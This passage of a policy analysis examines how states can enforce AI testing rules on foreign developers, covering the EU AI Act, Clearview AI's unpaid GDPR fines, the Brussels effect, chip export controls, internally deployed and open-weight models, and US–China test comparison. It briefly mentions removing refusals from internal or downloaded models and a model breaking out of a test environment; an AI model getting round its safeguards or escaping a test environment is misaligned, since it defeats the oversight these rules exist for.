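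China and the United States also vote in SC 42, where their experts can work on test methods without a summit. Even if China made a shared method mandatory and the United States left it voluntary, companies in both countries could produce comparable results. The two governments would need those results to check a promise about testing.

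## Where compliance stops at the border

Comparable test results help a government only if it can get them, and a developer in another country may refuse to share them. Any parliament can write a law that covers companies worldwide, but to make a foreign company obey it, the state usually needs control over something the company does not want to lose.

### What a state can reach

A state's leverage over a foreign AI developer most often comes from the company's customers in its territory. The state can forbid sales to them, a threat that is stronger the more valuable those sales are. If the developer has assets or staff there, the state can also seize bank balances and buildings to pay a fine, question staff and, in serious cases, arrest them. A state whose own firms make something the developer can't easily buy elsewhere, such as advanced chips, can withhold it even if the developer sells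 nothing in the country.

The EU AI Act's reach depends mostly on where a model is sold. Article 2, in the amended text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is based in the EU. Before placing a model on that market, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Under Article 54, as published by the same site, the representative checks that the provider has met its duties, including testing, and keeps the technical documents for ten years. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

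A representative under Article 54 gives officials a contact in Europe and perhaps an early warning of problems. But the article does not make the representative pay the provider's fines, and a small firm hired as the representative may not know whether a laboratory in California allowed ten attempts or a hundred in its tests.

The Act also covers importers and distributors, who may be easier to find than the developer. A ban on nudification apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, took effect in the EU on 2 December 2026. The Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach users, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

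In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek told the Italian data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

### How Clearview AI resisted its fines

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, had very little to lose in Europe. It copies pictures of faces from the internet, including those of millions of Europeans, and sells searches of the collection to police forces and security agencies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version cover foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in Europe.

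| Authority | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in April 2023 |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continued violations |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million, excluding the conditional Dutch penalties. The French regulator imposed its second penalty because Clearview sent no proof of compliance within two months, according to *Facial recognition*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board. A spokesperson for the regulator told TechCrunch in 2023 that the company had not paid any of it. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, said Clearview was ignoring all the EU authorities and that none had found a way to enforce its fines and bans.

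After France fined Clearview, its chief executive denied that EU privacy law covered the company and said it had no customers or offices in France (Fortune, 2024). He was probably wrong about the law, but the lack of offices mattered more. The Dutch orders effectively required Clearview to stop operating in the EU, according to the Library of Congress's *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). A company that says it has no European customers can ignore such an order without losing revenue.

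US courts will often enforce a foreign judgment that awards compensation, but they traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines, so a European regulator cannot rely on them to collect its own. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

A lawsuit in Illinois was much more effective because Clearview could not ignore an American court. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the company under the state's biometric privacy law, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling its face database to most private businesses in the United States.

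European enforcement efforts have since turned to Clearview's leaders. The Dutch regulator has considered penalising the company's directors personally, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose executives to jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). That threat mainly affects executives who want to travel to Europe.

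Clearview contested its fine in court only in Britain, where it won the first round in 2023. The tribunal held that Clearview's work fell outside data protection law because the company served only foreign law enforcement and national security agencies and their contractors (DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025)). The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025. It held that a private company is not exempt from the law just because its clients are foreign states, and that "behavioural monitoring" can include automatically collecting and sorting data for someone else to use later (Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025)).

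The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal on 19–21 October 2026 (Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*), and no ruling had been reported by early December. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If the regulator wins, a lower tribunal still has to decide whether the fine was justified, and any fine it upholds would then have to be collected from New York.

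### Why a large AI company is different

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have European subsidiaries, staff and many paying customers, so European authorities can question people and pursue assets, but collecting fines can still be slow. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, or less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and companies can spend years appealing.

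Still, these companies tend to change their practices while they argue. Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026) reported that Ireland fined Google €403 million in September 2026 over complaints dating back to 2018. By then Google had made several changes to how it processes user data (The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026)). Eight years is too long to wait for a ruling on a frontier model, which its developer may replace within months. But a company that expects to stay in Europe has a reason to fix the problem before the ruling.

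The value of the European market also limits what the EU can demand. Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion makes a profit of €1 billion a year in Europe. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be €1.2 billion. If the developer expected to pay that every year, it would do better to leave. The EU would then have no more influence over it than over Clearview, and a criminal could still use its model to attack a European hospital.

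The developer's home government may also take its side. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. European officials therefore have to consider what a fine on an American developer might cost European exporters.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules without a treaty. The effect is de facto when a company adopts the EU's rules for its products everywhere, and de jure when that company then lobbies its own government to impose the same rules on its competitors. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts both in Guatemala, whose companies would have to follow the EU's AI rules to keep European customers.

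In her 2020 book, Bradford gave five conditions for the effect:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and power to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules protect people who will not move away, such as consumers, so a company cannot escape by relocating.
- Making one product for the whole world is cheaper or easier than making several.

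The EU meets the first condition for most developers and the fourth for nearly all. It may not meet the second, because its AI Office is small. The last condition is the hardest to judge. Siegmann and Anderljung examined it in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the AI Act was still a draft. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread both de facto and de jure, and thought the de facto effect was most likely among large American companies with high-risk systems.

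Companies have since shown that they can split their products by region. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after the American launch, and blamed EU competition law for the delay. Meta released Llama 4 that month under a licence that did not let people and companies based in the EU use its multimodal models, although they could use other firms' products built on them. OpenAI left the European Economic Area and Switzerland out of the July 2025 launch of its ChatGPT agent and added them later. After a scandal over sexualised images in January 2026, X blocked its Grok chatbot from producing some pictures of real people, but only in places where such pictures were illegal.

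These disputes mostly concerned competition, privacy or harmful images, and none of the companies was avoiding a test for dangerous capabilities. But the disputes show that a developer can change a feature or postpone a launch for one region fairly cheaply, whereas training a separate frontier model for Europe would cost more. If the developer tests a model's ability to help with biological weapons before a European launch, the result also applies to that model in America. European law can therefore get models tested that will be used elsewhere more easily than it can prevent their release there, because a developer can run the test, get an unfavourable result and launch only in America.

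Contracts can extend European rules to companies that the EU AI Act does not cover. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) looks at South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, and distinguishes companies the Act covers directly from those that face audit clauses or need evidence of AI governance to win European business. A Kenyan software company might face these demands even if the Act never applies to it. A frontier developer is in a stronger position to refuse them, since its customers often need its model more than it needs any one customer.

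The de jure effect has been weaker in the United States. *Trust but Verify* points out that New York and Illinois followed California's law. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects to treating companies' adoption of European rules as approval of European values. A Guatemalan firm may comply because it cannot afford to lose the European market, and its government had no vote on the Act.

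### Chips as a condition

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The controls can also cover chips made abroad with American technology. A government could make the same export licences conditional on safety testing.

One American rule came close to this. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have given companies building large data centres in many countries easier access to chips if they met US security standards. It would have made a voluntary cybersecurity document a condition of supplying chips abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, though he could have asked for safety test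 results.

Chip controls have a practical limit, because a developer keeps the chips it has already bought. They also give Chinese developers a reason to switch to Huawei's chips, which makes those who switch harder to influence. Other governments can restrict supplies too. The Netherlands controls exports from ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. China announced sweeping controls on rare earths in October 2025, then suspended them the next month under a truce with Washington. A country that made chip sales conditional on safety tests would have to expect similar retaliation.

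### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use its best model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Internal versions may be more dangerous than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often remove refusals from internal versions and may let them change code or start training runs.

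Pistillo calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers a company's internal use of its own models. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. The Act might therefore cover an internal model that engineers use in Dublin but not one used only in San Francisco, unless lawyers could show that its output was used in Europe. The exemption for research before release adds to the doubt. California's and New York's laws mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that neither defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before some duties apply.

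A shared standard could help by requiring developers to test a model before their employees get it, rather than before release, but foreign regulators would not learn from it that the model exists. Mutual recognition would work better because the home government is best placed to inspect the company, and other governments could accept its findings. But the home government needs the power to inspect, and California has no right to test models itself. Chip controls take effect earlier than any sales ban, since training needs chips whether or not customers ever see the model. Only countries that supply the chips could impose these controls.

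### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, copies spread to computers it does not control. The Commission can ask for a recall, but the developer cannot delete those copies. People can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, often for a tiny fraction of the cost of building it.

A common test of an open model is useful mainly before the model is published. It should measure what the model can do after an attempt to remove its safeguards, because someone will try to remove them. Mutual recognition could then spare a developer from repeating the test in every country, although one laboratory's mistake would affect every country that relied on its result. The AI Act exempts developers of many open models from having to appoint a representative, but not developers of open models with systemic risk.

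After a developer publishes a model, regulators can still act against a cloud company that hosts it in their territory or a business that builds a product on it, but they can do very little about a criminal with a copy. Chip controls may slow the developer's next model and make a very large model harder to run, but they will not retrieve a model that has already been released.

### Military use

The AI Act does not apply to systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. The Act's explanation, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military uses. That law regulates how armies fight and does not set testing procedures for developers, such as the number of attempts allowed in a hacking test.

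The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to banks and to an army still has its civilian duties. But a version built only for an intelligence agency could fall outside the Act, even though it might be just as likely as the civilian version to break out of a test environment. Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, warns that the exemption could create further uncertainty in security law, where military, police and intelligence work already overlap.

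Defence ministries could adopt a shared standard voluntarily, and some probably would, because armies also need to know whether their software will follow instructions. Mutual recognition is unlikely outside close alliances. Chip controls can limit a rival's military AI, which the US government has given as a main reason for them, but a rival that cannot buy chips has no reason to share its test results. International civilian studies tend to leave out military AI. Qiao and colleagues, for example, called it an important part of safety governance but excluded it from their assessment.

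### Test evidence that stays secret

The evidence behind a dangerous-capability test can itself be dangerous, since a complete record of how a model helped plan a biological attack would be useful to an attacker. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and governments may classify results about their own companies' hacking tools.

Some laws also forbid disclosure. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the AI Office asked a Chinese developer for its test logs, the company might have to break either European or Chinese law.

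A common reporting format would help a little, because a developer could disclose the method, number of tries and result for each task without publishing the dangerous answers. A foreign regulator would still have to trust the summary. Mutual recognition exists for this situation, but governments are least willing to grant it for the most sensitive tests, as they have shown with computer security products. A state could demand evidence in exchange for chips, though the developer's home government might forbid the exchange.

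### When national rules conflict

China's recommended test for chatbots checks that they avoid politically unacceptable answers. An American agency looking to buy "truth-seeking" AI might reject a chatbot for avoiding those answers. Companies can offer different versions in different countries, as they already do with features. An international standard on which answers are acceptable would probably fail, but one limited to dangers most governments recognise, such as biological weapons, has a better chance.

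Mutual recognition works when two countries have the same requirements but check them differently, not when one country requires what the other forbids. Using chip supply as leverage would only let the stronger supplier impose its own requirements, and the other country might then refuse to recognise the test results.

### One test for Chinese and American developers

Neither the United States nor China lets the other's officials inspect its AI laboratories. The two countries had a similar dispute over company accounts. For more than a decade, China refused to give the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, full access to the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States. In 2020 Congress passed a law that could remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges after three years without inspections, and it later cut the period to two years.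 China agreed to inspections in August 2022. American inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board said it had complete access.

China can accept American inspectors when its companies stand to lose enough. But in August 2022, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The companies with the most sensitive files may have preferred to give up the market rather than accept inspection. A frontier model is more sensitive than an audit file, and Chinese developers depend much less on American customers than those companies did on American investors.

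The United States and China could use the same test without exchanging inspectors. Each would run a method agreed in SC 42 on its own developers' models. To check that their laboratories got similar results, both could first test the same downloadable model, much as Singapore and South Korea did. The American institute already tests Chinese models whose weights are public. Chinese testers can't do the same with closed American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. A laboratory in a third country, perhaps Singapore, could test both sides' commercial models as a paying customer, though it would not have access to their internal models.

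Matching results on a public model would show that both laboratories knew how to run the test, but not that either had run it honestly on its own country's best model. A government that found something alarming could withhold the result.
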